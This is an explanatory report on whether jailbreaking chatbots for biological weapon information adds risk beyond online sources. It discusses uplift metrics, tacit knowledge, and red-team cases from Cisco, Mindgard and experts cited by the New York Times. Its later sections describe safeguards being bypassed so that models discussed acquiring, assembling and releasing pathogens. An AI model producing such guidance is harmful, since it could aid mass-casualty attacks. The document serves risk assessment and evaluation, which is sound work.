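# Jailbreaking language models for biological weapon ingredients: what it adds to information already online

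## What is being asked and how added risk is measured

Large language models are computer programs that write text in response to written requests, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. They learn from an enormous amount of published writing, including biology textbooks and journal articles, so they can answer many technical questions about pathogens and toxins. Their developers train them to refuse requests about biological weapons, but users sometimes get an answer anyway. Researchers disagree about how much such an answer helps someone who wants to cause harm and could have used a search engine or a library instead.

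Comparing the model with a search engine is the hard part of measuring added risk. An alarming answer increases the danger only if it enables the person reading it to do something they couldn't do before. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study from Amazon by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), starts from this premise. Under its framework, a harmful output is not enough to establish added risk unless evaluators have specified who the attacker is, what that person could find without the model, and how to score the result.

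### How refusals work and how they fail

Developers commonly teach a model to refuse by training it further on requests about forbidden topics, each paired with a refusal, until refusing becomes the most likely reply to any similar request. They can also begin every conversation with an instruction telling the model to decline a subject. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used both methods to make models refuse mathematics and multiple-choice biology questions, then bypassed the refusals and checked the answers. The gentlest ways of bypassing them restored nearly all of the original accuracy, which suggests that refusal training mostly changes what a model will output and deletes little of what it has learned.

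A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Because trained refusals can fail this way, some developers add a safety classifier, a separate model that screens the conversation and blocks dangerous content in the request or reply. A jailbreak then has to get past both the main model's refusals and the classifier.

A model's safeguards consist of trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and account bans. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of research on AI risks, describes them as improved but still imperfect. They also depend on the developer running the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it on their own machine, where the developer's filters and account bans don't apply and the refusals can be trained away.

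### "Ingredients" and the stages of an attack

News that a jailbreak produced "the ingredients" of a biological weapon could mean that the model gave the name of an agent (the organism or toxin that does the harm), a list of the materials needed to make it, or instructions for using those materials. These would help an attacker to very different degrees, which is easiest to see by laying out what an attack involves.

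Analysts divide the process in slightly different ways. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) has five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, by Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), has six, each labeled with the kind of barrier involved. Four stages are enough for most purposes.

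| Stage | Main barrier | What a list of materials contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of agent and plan | Information | Little, because the list presupposes a choice |
| Acquisition | Physical access; screening of orders | What to look for, but no access to it |
| Production | Tacit knowledge | Little without instructions and practice |
| Delivery | Physical and operational | Nothing |

Unlike a list of ingredients, instructions also cover production. But production is the stage where tacit knowledge matters most, the skill that people learn by practice and that written instructions do not fully convey. OpenAI's study accordingly warned that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat.

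### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Uplift is how much better people do with a model and the internet than with the internet alone. What they achieve with search engines and published sources but no language model is the internet-only baseline. If success means completing some defined task, uplift is a difference between two probabilities:

$$U = P(\text{success with internet and model}) - P(\text{success with internet only})$$

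The same two numbers also give a ratio:

$$R = \frac{P(\text{success with internet and model})}{P(\text{success with internet only})}$$

Not everyone uses "uplift" this way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) comes close, describing "uplift studies" as tests of how much a model increases a would-be attacker's capabilities. But *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting uses, including any gain in human performance from AI and, in an OpenAI document, the change from one model version to the next. The baseline also varies. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, compares a model with the tools available in 2021, whereas trial participants search the internet as it is on the day of the trial.

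The difference and the ratio can give opposite impressions of the same model. Suppose that 1,000 people attempt something, and a model raises each person's chance of success from 5% to 6%. The ratio is only 1.2, but the expected number of extra successes is ten. Now suppose that ten people attempt something much harder, and the model raises each person's chance from one in a million to ten in a million. The ratio is 10, but the expected number of extra successes is about 0.0001. (These figures and those in the other small examples below are invented.) The expected added harm is the number of attempts times the difference times the damage each success would do.

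Baselines sit near zero because an attacker has to get through every stage. If $p_1$ to $p_4$ are the chances of passing each of the four stages, given success in the ones before, then

$$P(\text{success}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4$$

If the chance of success is 50% for choosing an agent, 10% for acquiring it, 1% for producing it and 10% for delivering it, the chance of succeeding at all four stages is 5 in 100,000. A model that made the choice of agent certain to succeed would double the total to 10 in 100,000, which is the most that help with choosing could do. A model that raised production from 1% to 10% would multiply the total by ten. The added risk therefore depends heavily on which stage a model helps with, and Anterola and colleagues conclude that even very large gains at the stages that depend on information may barely change the total while the physical stages stay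 hard.

They caution that simply multiplying the stage probabilities understates the risk, because acquisition and delivery each offer several routes, and the chance that at least one works is higher than the chance for any single route. They also note that laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design may be lowering barriers that used to be physical or depend on tacit knowledge. More basically, nobody has measured the stage probabilities. Successful sophisticated attacks are so rare that there is almost nothing to check them against, so the numbers in any such model are expert guesses.

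Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) shows how a modest change in percentage points can add substantially to risk when it applies to a large population. Righetti considered a hypothetical AI system that enables a further 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to synthesise a virus, and also helps them plan an attack. He estimated that there are roughly 20 million such graduates, so the system would add about two million people with the skill. Hardly any of them would want to use it, and his baseline is only 0.03 attempts a year per million people. Even so, his estimate of the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rose from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work, and their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.

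These figures are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% ranges run from 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI system and from 0.15% to 13% with it. The exercise assumes the AI system's capability, so it is not evidence that any existing model has it. Righetti also assumed that the graduates would become more likely to try, at 0.06 attempts per million. The uplift formula leaves out this change, and a trial that gives every participant the same task cannot detect it.

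### Two comparisons that people confuse

One comparison sets the internet against a model without safeguards. It shows how much useful help the model could give if it never refused. Another sets a model without safeguards against a jailbroken one, and shows how much of that help survives the jailbreak. Write $P_I$ for the chance of success with the internet only, $P_U$ for the internet plus an unguarded model, and $P_J$ for the internet plus a model that the user has to jailbreak. Then

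$$P_J - P_I = (P_U - P_I) - (P_U - P_J)$$

The left side of the equation is what a person gains by jailbreaking a chatbot. On the right, the first bracket is the gain from an unguarded model and the second is the loss from having to jailbreak a guarded one. If the chances of success are 5% with the internet, 15% with an unguarded model and 8% with a jailbroken one, the unguarded model adds ten percentage points, having to jailbreak takes away seven, and the attacker gains three.

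How much accuracy a model loses depends on the jailbreak. When Nikolić and colleagues compared jailbroken models with the same models before any refusal training, the drop ranged from little or none to 92%. The largest drop was in mathematics, on models that are now old, so the figure does not carry over to biology today. But it does show that a successful jailbreak can still produce a wrong answer, and a novice may be unable to tell. Users also lose time on failed attempts and risk having their accounts banned.

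A trial that gives participants a model with the safeguards switched off measures only $P_U - P_I$. This difference is useful because it gives a rough ceiling on what a jailbreak could yield and approximates the situation of somebody with an open-weight model of equal ability. It doesn't measure how well the safeguards hold. Some studies mix models with and without safeguards. In OpenAI's study, the biology experts had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse, while the students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals. Any difference between the experts' and students' gains could therefore reflect expertise, safeguards or both.

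### How to read a trial

To estimate uplift, researchers randomly assign participants to a treatment group, which has the model and the internet, or a control group, which has only the internet. With enough people, random assignment makes the groups similar in everything else, so a difference in results is probably due to the model. In a crossover design, which Gupta and colleagues used for part of their sample, the same people work first without the model and then with it.

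Keeping the control group free of AI has become difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, points out that search engines now build AI into their results and that participants can open a chatbot at home. If the control group gets help from AI, the measured difference shrinks and the model looks less useful than it is.

Chance also affects the result, because another random split of the same people would have given a somewhat different number. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range around the measured effect calculated so that, if the study were repeated many times, 95% of such ranges would contain the true effect. Suppose five of 50 people succeed in the control group and eight of 50 in the treatment group. The measured uplift is six percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about minus 7 to plus 19. The trial therefore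 found no statistically significant effect, but it also cannot rule out a near tripling of the success rate.

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives an example in which a study with 30 people per group has less than 20% power to detect a true effect of 0.4 standard deviations. That figure is consistent with the strict significance threshold of 0.005 that the guidelines recommend. At the usual threshold of 0.05, power would be about a third, which is still low. Rare outcomes require larger trials. A trial needs roughly 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 5% to 10%.

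A statistically significant effect can still be trivial, so Gupta and colleagues also required a gain of at least 10% of the scoring range before they counted uplift as material. OpenAI raised the opposite worry, that conventional statistics guard mainly against false alarms, while in this field a missed danger may do far more harm. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), by Ethan Romero-Severson and colleagues, rejects formal hypothesis testing for uplift studies in favour of close description of how AI changes the way novices handle errors. Such description can show how a model helps, but it does not provide an estimate of how often, which is needed to calculate risk.

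### What each kind of evidence can show

Nobody can ethically run the decisive experiment, in which volunteers try to build a biological weapon with and without a chatbot. National security laws, weapons treaties and the danger of publishing the results rule out many other experiments. Researchers often use similar but harmless procedures instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls benign proxy tasks. These measurements are still noisy, and experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said credible baselines are hard to set, partly because of tacit knowledge and the variability of biological data.

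Arguments about public information can show that a fact has already been published, but not that a novice would find it, recognise it and combine it with the rest. Tests of jailbroken models show whether a model gives an answer and, if specialists check it, whether the answer is right. They can't estimate uplift, meaning how much the model adds, unless they include a comparison group using only the internet. Question tests with such a group can estimate uplift in knowledge.

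Planning trials cover more of the chain, since participants write out a whole attack and experts grade it. No one carries the plans out, so the grades are predictions. Laboratory trials are the only experiments that fully test tacit knowledge, because participants have to make a procedure work themselves, but their expense limits the number of people and tasks. Real cases involve actual intent, but there are few of them, and a record that an attacker consulted a chatbot doesn't show what that person would have done without it. Developers and forecasters combine this evidence into judgements about overall risk. As Anterola and colleagues observe of expert estimates in this field, nobody can validate such judgements against attacks that have never happened.

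## The claim that the information is already public

Language models learn from published text, so most of what a chatbot could reveal about a pathogen is already in a journal, a textbook or a web page. On this view, a user who jailbreaks a chatbot gets little that a patient reader couldn't find in a library. Biosecurity experts told the New York Times that chatbots had given them detailed advice on weapons. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied in April 2026 that the outputs reflect publicly available information and do not enable real-world harm, though they acknowledged continuing risks.

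A stronger version of the argument adds that lack of information was never the main obstacle. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, held that anyone with above-average search skills could already find much, if not all, of what a chatbot offers on the subject, and that this information is of limited use to an attacker. Pathogens are living organisms that evolve and react to handling, so their behaviour is hard to predict at every stage of making a weapon, and people learn to cope with this only through long trial and error. Lentzos and colleagues therefore judged skill in handling pathogens a greater barrier than getting hold of the material. They also argued that if biological weapons were simple to make, more states and terrorist groups would have got satisfactory results.

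The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded in January 2024 that language models did not significantly increase the risk, because they provided nothing beyond what was already on the internet. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) cites the commission in support of a similar conclusion, and adds that no harm can occur until somebody physically makes and releases something. OpenAI's researchers said after their 2024 trial that protocols were easier to find online than they had expected.

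These verdicts were about models from 2023 and 2024, which today's models far outperform. But the claim about skill doesn't depend much on how good the model is. If an attacker lacks practice, a more knowledgeable chatbot may be hardly any better at providing it.

### What a search engine does not do

A published fact can still be out of reach for someone who doesn't know the technical term to search for or which of several conflicting accounts to trust. In a 2023 passage that Lentzos and colleagues quote, OpenAI named as a key risk GPT-4's ability to produce "publicly accessible but difficult-to-find" information, saving users research time and putting the material in a form that non-experts can understand.

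Anthropic argues in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading material, and that a website cannot help in real time when someone has trouble with an unfamiliar process. It says a sufficiently advanced model might point the user to reliable information, explain know-how that is hard to find in writing, and interpret the user's data as they work. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, similarly saw a "stark qualitative difference" between typing a question and getting all the information put together, and searching for the pieces oneself and probably failing.

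A harmless example is a beginner whose yeast won't grow. Using a search engine, they have to guess at a cause, search for it, and work out whether a page about somebody else's equipment applies to theirs. If they instead describe what they did to a chatbot, the reply may identify a step they skipped, explain a word they didn't know and suggest what to check next. Every fact in that reply may be public, but the user gains a selection of the facts that matter to their problem.

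A chatbot may also raise matters that the user never thought of. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company hired to test its chatbot, told the New York Times that it was answering questions he "hadn't thought to ask". This differs from a search engine, where a novice often doesn't know what to look up. But the episode is weak evidence of uplift, because Relman is an expert and was not comparing the chatbot with what a novice could find online. He also declined to name the pathogen or the company, Futurism reports, so outsiders cannot check the answers. Alex Sanderford, who heads safety policy and enforcement at Anthropic, responded that plausible-sounding text is very different from what someone would need in order to act.

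A chatbot's ability to correct mistakes is also limited. It can diagnose only what the user describes or photographs, and a beginner may leave out an important detail because it looked normal. The reply may be wrong, and a chatbot usually gives only one fluent answer, while search results show several sources whose disagreement can warn the reader of an error.

Anthropic told the press that its chatbot's outputs reflect public information. A year earlier, it had put extra protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons. The two positions are compatible because the protections address how much help a person gets in using the facts, not where the facts came from.

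### Tacit knowledge

Whether that help matters depends largely on how much of the necessary skill can be put into words. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, traces the idea of tacit knowledge in the natural sciences to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who argued that scientists rely on learned practices and shared traditions as well as explicit methods.

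Moving liquid between containers gives a simple example. Biologists do this with a pipette, a very precise dropper, and a written protocol may tell them to pipette "gently". As Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, explains, how gently depends on the molecule, the volume, the thickness of the liquid and the instrument. Experienced researchers develop a feel for it, while a beginner following the same words can ruin a sample without knowing why. (A reader who had worked with DNA objected under the essay that this was somewhat exaggerated, since most solutions need only ordinary coordination and a basic knowledge of the instrument.)

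Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefense at George Mason University, has done much to apply the idea to weapons. She argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015) that developing biological weapons is slow, difficult and expensive, and rarely achieves what its sponsors expect, however much they invest. She sets out the consequences for AI in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, using the Soviet anthrax weapon as her main example.

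A Russian institute designed the weapon and sent extensive protocols and samples to a production plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. Even with these materials, training and state funding, the plant's staff could not produce the weapon just by following the instructions, and success took five years. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the plant's equipment, staff and surroundings took another three years of experiments, and the resulting weapon differed from the Russian original.

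Ben Ouagrham-Gormley divides tacit knowledge by who holds it. Individuals have personal skills, including some they don't realise affect the result. Teams have communal knowledge that no single member fully possesses, and it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Organisations have habits of working and reasoning that help or hinder learning. A secret programme has difficulty building up any of this knowledge, because precautions against detection also stop people from learning from one another.

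Kathleen Vogel, a scholar of science and security policy, reached a similar conclusion from her study of a former Soviet plant in Kazakhstan. In *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, she argues that making a militarily useful biological weapon takes more than "money, recipes, equipment, and infrastructure", because essential skills lie in the workers' accumulated experience. She was examining a different fear, that unemployed Soviet scientists would take their expertise abroad. In a 2006 article, *Bioweapons proliferation*, she also warned that existing accounts of tacit knowledge were too undeveloped for assessing the threat or designing policy.

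On this account, a chatbot adds to explicit instructions that were already plentiful. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that new tools bring their own problems, and George Mason University (2024) summarises her view that solving them requires new forms of expertise.

The Soviet cases are strong evidence that documents alone can fail. They are weaker evidence about a lone attacker, because the plants were meant to produce military weapons on an industrial scale. Someone attempting less might avoid some of the difficulties, but would also have no colleagues to learn from. The Stepnogorsk case can also support the view that AI adds something to published documents. Written protocols left gaps there, which visiting experts filled by answering questions and watching the work. A chatbot can also answer questions, which makes it more useful than written protocols, but it cannot do the physical work for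 the user, and it did not design the process. Much of the disagreement is about how closely a chatbot resembles the visiting experts rather than the documents.

### The argument that the barrier is overstated

Brent and McKelvey (2025) make the most direct case against the tacit-knowledge argument in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the American think-tank RAND. They contend that safety assessments underestimate the danger because they wrongly assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge, and because they rely on poor tests.

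Brent and McKelvey argue that a piece of know-how is no longer tacit once somebody has put it into words. They therefore break the supposed tacit-knowledge barrier into separate capabilities, which they call "elements of success", and ask whether a language model can give guidance on each. Examples include acquiring materials and carrying out technical procedures. They also review past efforts to document how scientists construct pathogens, and take these as evidence that text can convey such tasks.

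Brent and McKelvey's main human example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives for an attack in 2011. He had no formal scientific training, relied heavily on online sources, and overcame repeated setbacks by adjusting his methods. They consider his chemistry more complex than the laboratory manipulations used in work with animal viruses. If they are right, apprenticeship is less necessary than many analysts suppose.

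Brent and McKelvey held dialogues with three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). They judged that the models gave accurate guidance on producing a virus, and concluded that such models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. They proposed a set of tests that cover each element of success, but conceded in the June 2025 preprint that it may already be too late for this to do much good.

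The Norwegian case is weaker evidence than it first appears. The attacker had the internet but no language model, so his success raises the internet-only baseline and doesn't by itself show what a model would add. If anything, it supports the claim that the information is already public. It is also a single case chosen because he succeeded, so it doesn't show how many people tried something similar and failed. Lentzos and colleagues stress that organisms are unpredictable and change as people work with them, and his work with explosives had no close counterpart to this.

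The dialogues are better evidence because they concern biology and actual models. They show that three models could give a great deal of relevant guidance. But such dialogues include no comparison group with only the internet, and no novice tried to follow the guidance in a laboratory. Experts who question a model also know what to ask and can recognise a good answer. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, made a related point in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, which discusses the RAND paper. He said that having the right genetic material is still some way from having a working virus.

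Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's article counters Brent and McKelvey's definition, though it doesn't mention them. She argues that analysts make the barrier look small by treating tacit knowledge as a set of laboratory tips that people haven't written down yet. Some of it does become explicit when scientists work side by side and talk. But if a skilled person doesn't realise that a habit matters, nobody can write it down, and a model has no text to learn it from. She also points to experiments in which AI-generated instructions contained critical errors that a non-expert would have missed. In her view, even flawless instructions don't give someone the skill to carry them out or adjust them to local conditions.

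Brent and McKelvey could reply that an attacker needs only enough skill for one dangerous result, not everything an expert knows. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak develop this reply with colleagues at SecureBio in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They object to grouping everything from handling a pipette to diagnosing an unheard-of failure under the term “tacit knowledge”, and estimate how long it would take to learn each kind of skill.

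| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a whole protocol in order | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the need for expert judgement is a barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills, which many people acquire. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, a competition in engineering biology. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from a very small laboratory pilot in 2024.

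The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. The trouble at Stepnogorsk, where staff had to fit a process to a different plant, belongs in the table's last two rows, and SecureBio also expects such skills to take months or years to learn. They disagree about whether a dangerous result requires those skills. The student numbers show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but they don't settle this disagreement, because most of these students had teachers, proper equipment and no need to hide, and passing a course is much easier than producing a weapon.

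Götting suggested to Transformer that some knowledge may only seem tacit because people need years of experience to hold and connect so many scattered pieces of information, whereas a model can do so without it. If he is right, part of the tacit-knowledge barrier is a problem of finding and combining published material, which is where a model has the clearest advantage over a search engine. The need for physical dexterity and for knowledge that nobody has written down would remain.

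The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an unresolved debate over whether AI mainly makes people with existing expertise more efficient or enables novices. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument suggests that experts gain more, because they can judge an answer and test it in the lab. Most of the biosecurity specialists Transformer interviewed were also more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices.

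### Legal controls and DNA screening

Someone who knows what materials a weapon requires still has to obtain them. Many countries restrict by law who may possess dangerous pathogens and toxins, and export controls limit what suppliers may send abroad. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires states to maintain controls to keep biological, chemical and nuclear weapons out of the hands of non-state groups. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that, besides blocking individual purchases, export controls push a covert programme towards a mix of sources whose goods may not work well together, which forces it to run more experiments and exposes gaps in its knowledge.

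Companies that make DNA to order can also check orders against databases of dangerous sequences and, if an order raises concern, verify who the customer is and what the research is for. Transformer calls this screening a critical physical chokepoint between designing a weapon and creating one.

These controls do not rely on keeping the names of materials secret, so they apply equally whether a person learned what to look for from a library or from a jailbroken chatbot. A bare list of ingredients therefore adds little. Hiebert reported in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What’s the Real Risk?* that McKelvey and RAND's president, Jason Matheny, share the concern of Anterola and colleagues that technological advances are wearing down physical barriers. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that humans are still essential for carrying out the work.

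### How much one stage can change the whole

Multiplying the chances of passing each stage, as in the earlier example, makes the disagreement more precise. The numbers are again invented and estimate nothing about real attackers or real models. Suppose that a person has a probability of 0.8 of getting the necessary information right, 0.1 of acquiring the materials, 0.05 of producing the agent and 0.2 of delivering it. The total is then

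$$0.8 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.0008$$

Now give this person perfect information and change nothing else:

$$1 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.001$$

In this example, even a perfect source of the information raises the chance by only a quarter because, as the sceptic argues, most of the information is already public.

People who worry about chatbots expect the help to continue past the information stage, through explanations and advice when something goes wrong. Suppose that it also multiplies the chance at each of the other stages by 1.4:

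$$1 \times 0.14 \times 0.07 \times 0.28 \approx 0.0027$$

The total is now about 3.4 times what it was. No single stage improved dramatically, and production still fails 93% of the time, but three gains of 40% multiply to a factor of 2.7, which is then multiplied by the original 1.25.

The ceiling on help with a single stage follows from the same arithmetic. Let $p$ be the chance of passing that stage and $q$ the product of the chances at all the others, so that the total is $pq$. If help raises $p$ to $p'$ and leaves $q$ alone, the total changes by a factor of

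$$\frac{p'q}{pq} = \frac{p'}{p} \leq \frac{1}{p}$$

because no probability can exceed 1. At a stage that people already pass 80% of the time, the ceiling is 1.25. At one they pass 5% of the time, it is 20. The claim that the information is already public therefore amounts to saying that $p$ is high for information. That may be true of a trained biologist and false of a novice. If a novice had only a 0.2 chance of finding and understanding the right material, perfect information could multiply the total by five.

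The ceiling holds only if $q$ stays fixed, but in reality the stages are not independent. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced questions for testing models' hazardous knowledge, argues that some kinds of knowledge make it easier to overcome obstacles with materials and equipment. Information would then raise the chances at later stages too, as in the second calculation. Dependence can also reduce the gain, because people who find the information unaided are probably more capable than those who need a chatbot to get it. If those who need the chatbot are only half as likely as the others to pass the remaining stages, perfect information raises the total from 0.0008 to 0.0009, a factor of about 1.13.

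The calculation also treats each stage as a single try. A persistent person can fail and start again, as the Norwegian attacker did. With a 5% chance on each try, ten independent tries would give about a 40% chance of at least one success. Real tries take time and money, risk discovery, and are not independent if the person keeps repeating an unnoticed mistake. A chatbot would make later tries more likely to succeed if it identified the mistake, and less likely if it gave confident wrong advice.

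The product also leaves out the damage a successful attack would do. *The WMDP Benchmark* points out that knowledge of more dangerous threats can increase this damage even when the other obstacles remain.

Finally, easier access may draw in more people, which Righetti factored into his estimate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns that powerful AI could enable malicious but otherwise average people, and fears there may be many of them. Attacks remain extremely rare even though the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, which offers some reassurance about motives. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that having the skills doesn't necessarily translate into wanting to use a biological weapon. But people who choose to spend years training as biologists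 may be a poor guide to the motives of those who would turn to a chatbot for a shortcut.

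## Tests in which models were made to answer

Several groups have publicly described getting chatbots to answer questions about biological weapons, and three of these demonstrations drew wide press coverage in 2026. The networking company Cisco tested popular chatbots. A group of biosecurity experts showed their transcripts to the New York Times. Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, jailbroke two Chinese models. Cisco and Mindgard sell security services, so they may gain customers when people worry about unsafe models. Their findings could still be right, but this is a good reason to look at what each tester counted as a success and whether anyone checked the answers.

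| Who tested | Models | What counted as success | Who judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, in the Wall Street Journal (July 2026) | ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini | Potentially dangerous information about biological weapons | No expert check reported |
| Cisco, in its own study (May 2026) | 15 models that users cannot download | A yes-or-no label on each attempt, for harmful requests of every kind | Nobody after the original labelling |
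| Biosecurity experts, in the New York Times (April 2026) | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and one unnamed chatbot | Detailed guidance on making or using a weapon | The experts themselves and some outside specialists |
| Mindgard, on the BBC (September 2026) | Two Kimi models | A model discussing a forbidden topic | Nobody |

### Cisco and the 88% figure

The Wall Street Journal reported that Cisco's researchers bypassed the safeguards of all three chatbots within five turns of conversation. According to Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, Amy Chang, who leads this research at Cisco, said a persistent enough user can get past any model's protections. By 2024, OpenAI's internal tests had reportedly shown that extended questioning could draw increasingly dangerous biological guidance out of ChatGPT.

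Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, covered the investigation for The Next Web under a headline that ended "Attack success rates hit 88%." That figure appears to come from different work that Cisco had published two months earlier, on harmful requests of every kind, though a reader would naturally take it to mean that 88% of attempts to get information about biological weapons succeeded.

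*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single requests. The study also analysed 6,986 attacks spread over several messages, in which the attacker could respond to a refusal and try again. The success rate of these longer attacks ranged from 7.89% to 88.30% across the models. The 88.30% is an average over all the forbidden subjects in the test. The model with that rate had a rate of 43.47% when its reasoning mode was switched on, so that it worked through a request before answering.

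The subjects ranged from murder to branded content, and most combinations of model and subject had only five attacks. Five attacks cannot produce a success rate of 88.30%, because the nearest possible rates are 80% and 100%. A rate based on so few attacks would also be very imprecise, since four successes out of five are compatible with a true rate from about 28% to 99%.

Conley and Chang's "success" is a yes-or-no label for whether the attacker achieved the attempt's objective. They took the labels from Cisco's existing test data without judging the outcomes again, and they warn readers not to treat the result as an "absolute ground-truth harm rate". Cisco's team also included requests that were known to work well, and it tested the underlying models without the content filters that surround a finished product. These choices are sensible for finding weaknesses, but the resulting percentage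 is not the chance that an ordinary chatbot user gets a harmful answer, let alone a correct one.

The study is better evidence for its main point, which is about how to test safeguards. A model's failure rate on single requests poorly predicted its failure rate in longer conversations. One model's rate rose from 18.10% to 73.35% when the attacker could keep trying, while another's fell by nearly 35 percentage points. Every model failed at least once in both kinds of test.

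### The experts who spoke to the New York Times

The New York Times relied on transcripts instead of success rates. Scientists gave the newspaper more than a dozen exchanges. According to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, these went well beyond lists of ingredients. The chatbots discussed how to acquire genetic material, assemble pathogens and release them, and sometimes how to avoid detection. The transcripts don't show how often the chatbots refused, and the testers had good reason to pick their most worrying examples. It is also unclear how many of the answers required a jailbreak. SFist mentions users getting round the restrictions with known techniques in only some cases.

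David Relman, the Stanford microbiologist whose exchange with a chatbot was described earlier, tested it in the summer of 2025, before its public release, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint of the Times article. The company then added safeguards that Relman considered inadequate, so the public may never have had the version that alarmed him.

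Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, described worrying answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In a 2023 demonstration, he asked ChatGPT for help assembling a pathogen capable of mass casualties, put the unassembled components in test tubes, and had a colleague take them to a meeting for the White House on biological risks.

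Of the public demonstrations, this one comes closest to a chatbot supplying the ingredients of a weapon. The person who used the chatbot went from a conversation to a set of physical components. But he was a professional genetic engineer who could presumably have listed the components himself, and he knew how to obtain and handle them. The demonstration also stopped before production, with the components still unassembled.

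### Mindgard and the Kimi models

In July 2026 Mindgard jailbroke Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Their responses then covered how to make biological weapons and carry out assassinations. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told the BBC that a jailbroken model would "talk about any topic" and also produce unprompted ideas on other harmful subjects, according to Albanian Daily News' *Chinese AI tool Told Researchers How to Make Bioweapons* (2026).

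Mindgard counted the conversation as a failure because, in its view, the safeguards should have stopped the models from discussing these subjects at all. It did not check whether the advice on biological weapons would work, so the finding concerns the safeguards and leaves open whether the models' instructions were sound.

Vlădescu (2026), in *Un AI chinezesc învață pe oricine să facă arme biologice*, a Romanian account of the BBC report, writes that Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July, wrote again about a week later, and published a blog post on 12 September that left out key details of the method. Mindgard said that Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC asked it for comment. Moonshot replied that its model had generally shown a high refusal rate for such requests in internal tests. Both companies can be right, since a model may refuse nearly every direct request and still comply when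 someone uses a jailbreak.

### Who checked the answers

Anthropic's Alex Sanderford objected that plausible text isn't the same as usable help. The Mindgard demonstration doesn't resolve this objection because nobody assessed the content, and Cisco's tests don't resolve it either. The Journal asked specialists in biology and terrorism to look at some answers from real users' conversations with ChatGPT, not from Cisco's tests, and they judged some of the information dangerously accurate.

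The objection applies less to the Times transcripts, because people who knew the subject had read them. An anonymous scientist in the American Midwest had asked a Google research tool for a full protocol and received thousands of words. He said the response was not fully accurate but could still help someone with harmful intent. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the AI-generated attack concepts "remarkably creative and realistic". OpenAI disagreed about one of the ChatGPT examples, saying it would not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm.

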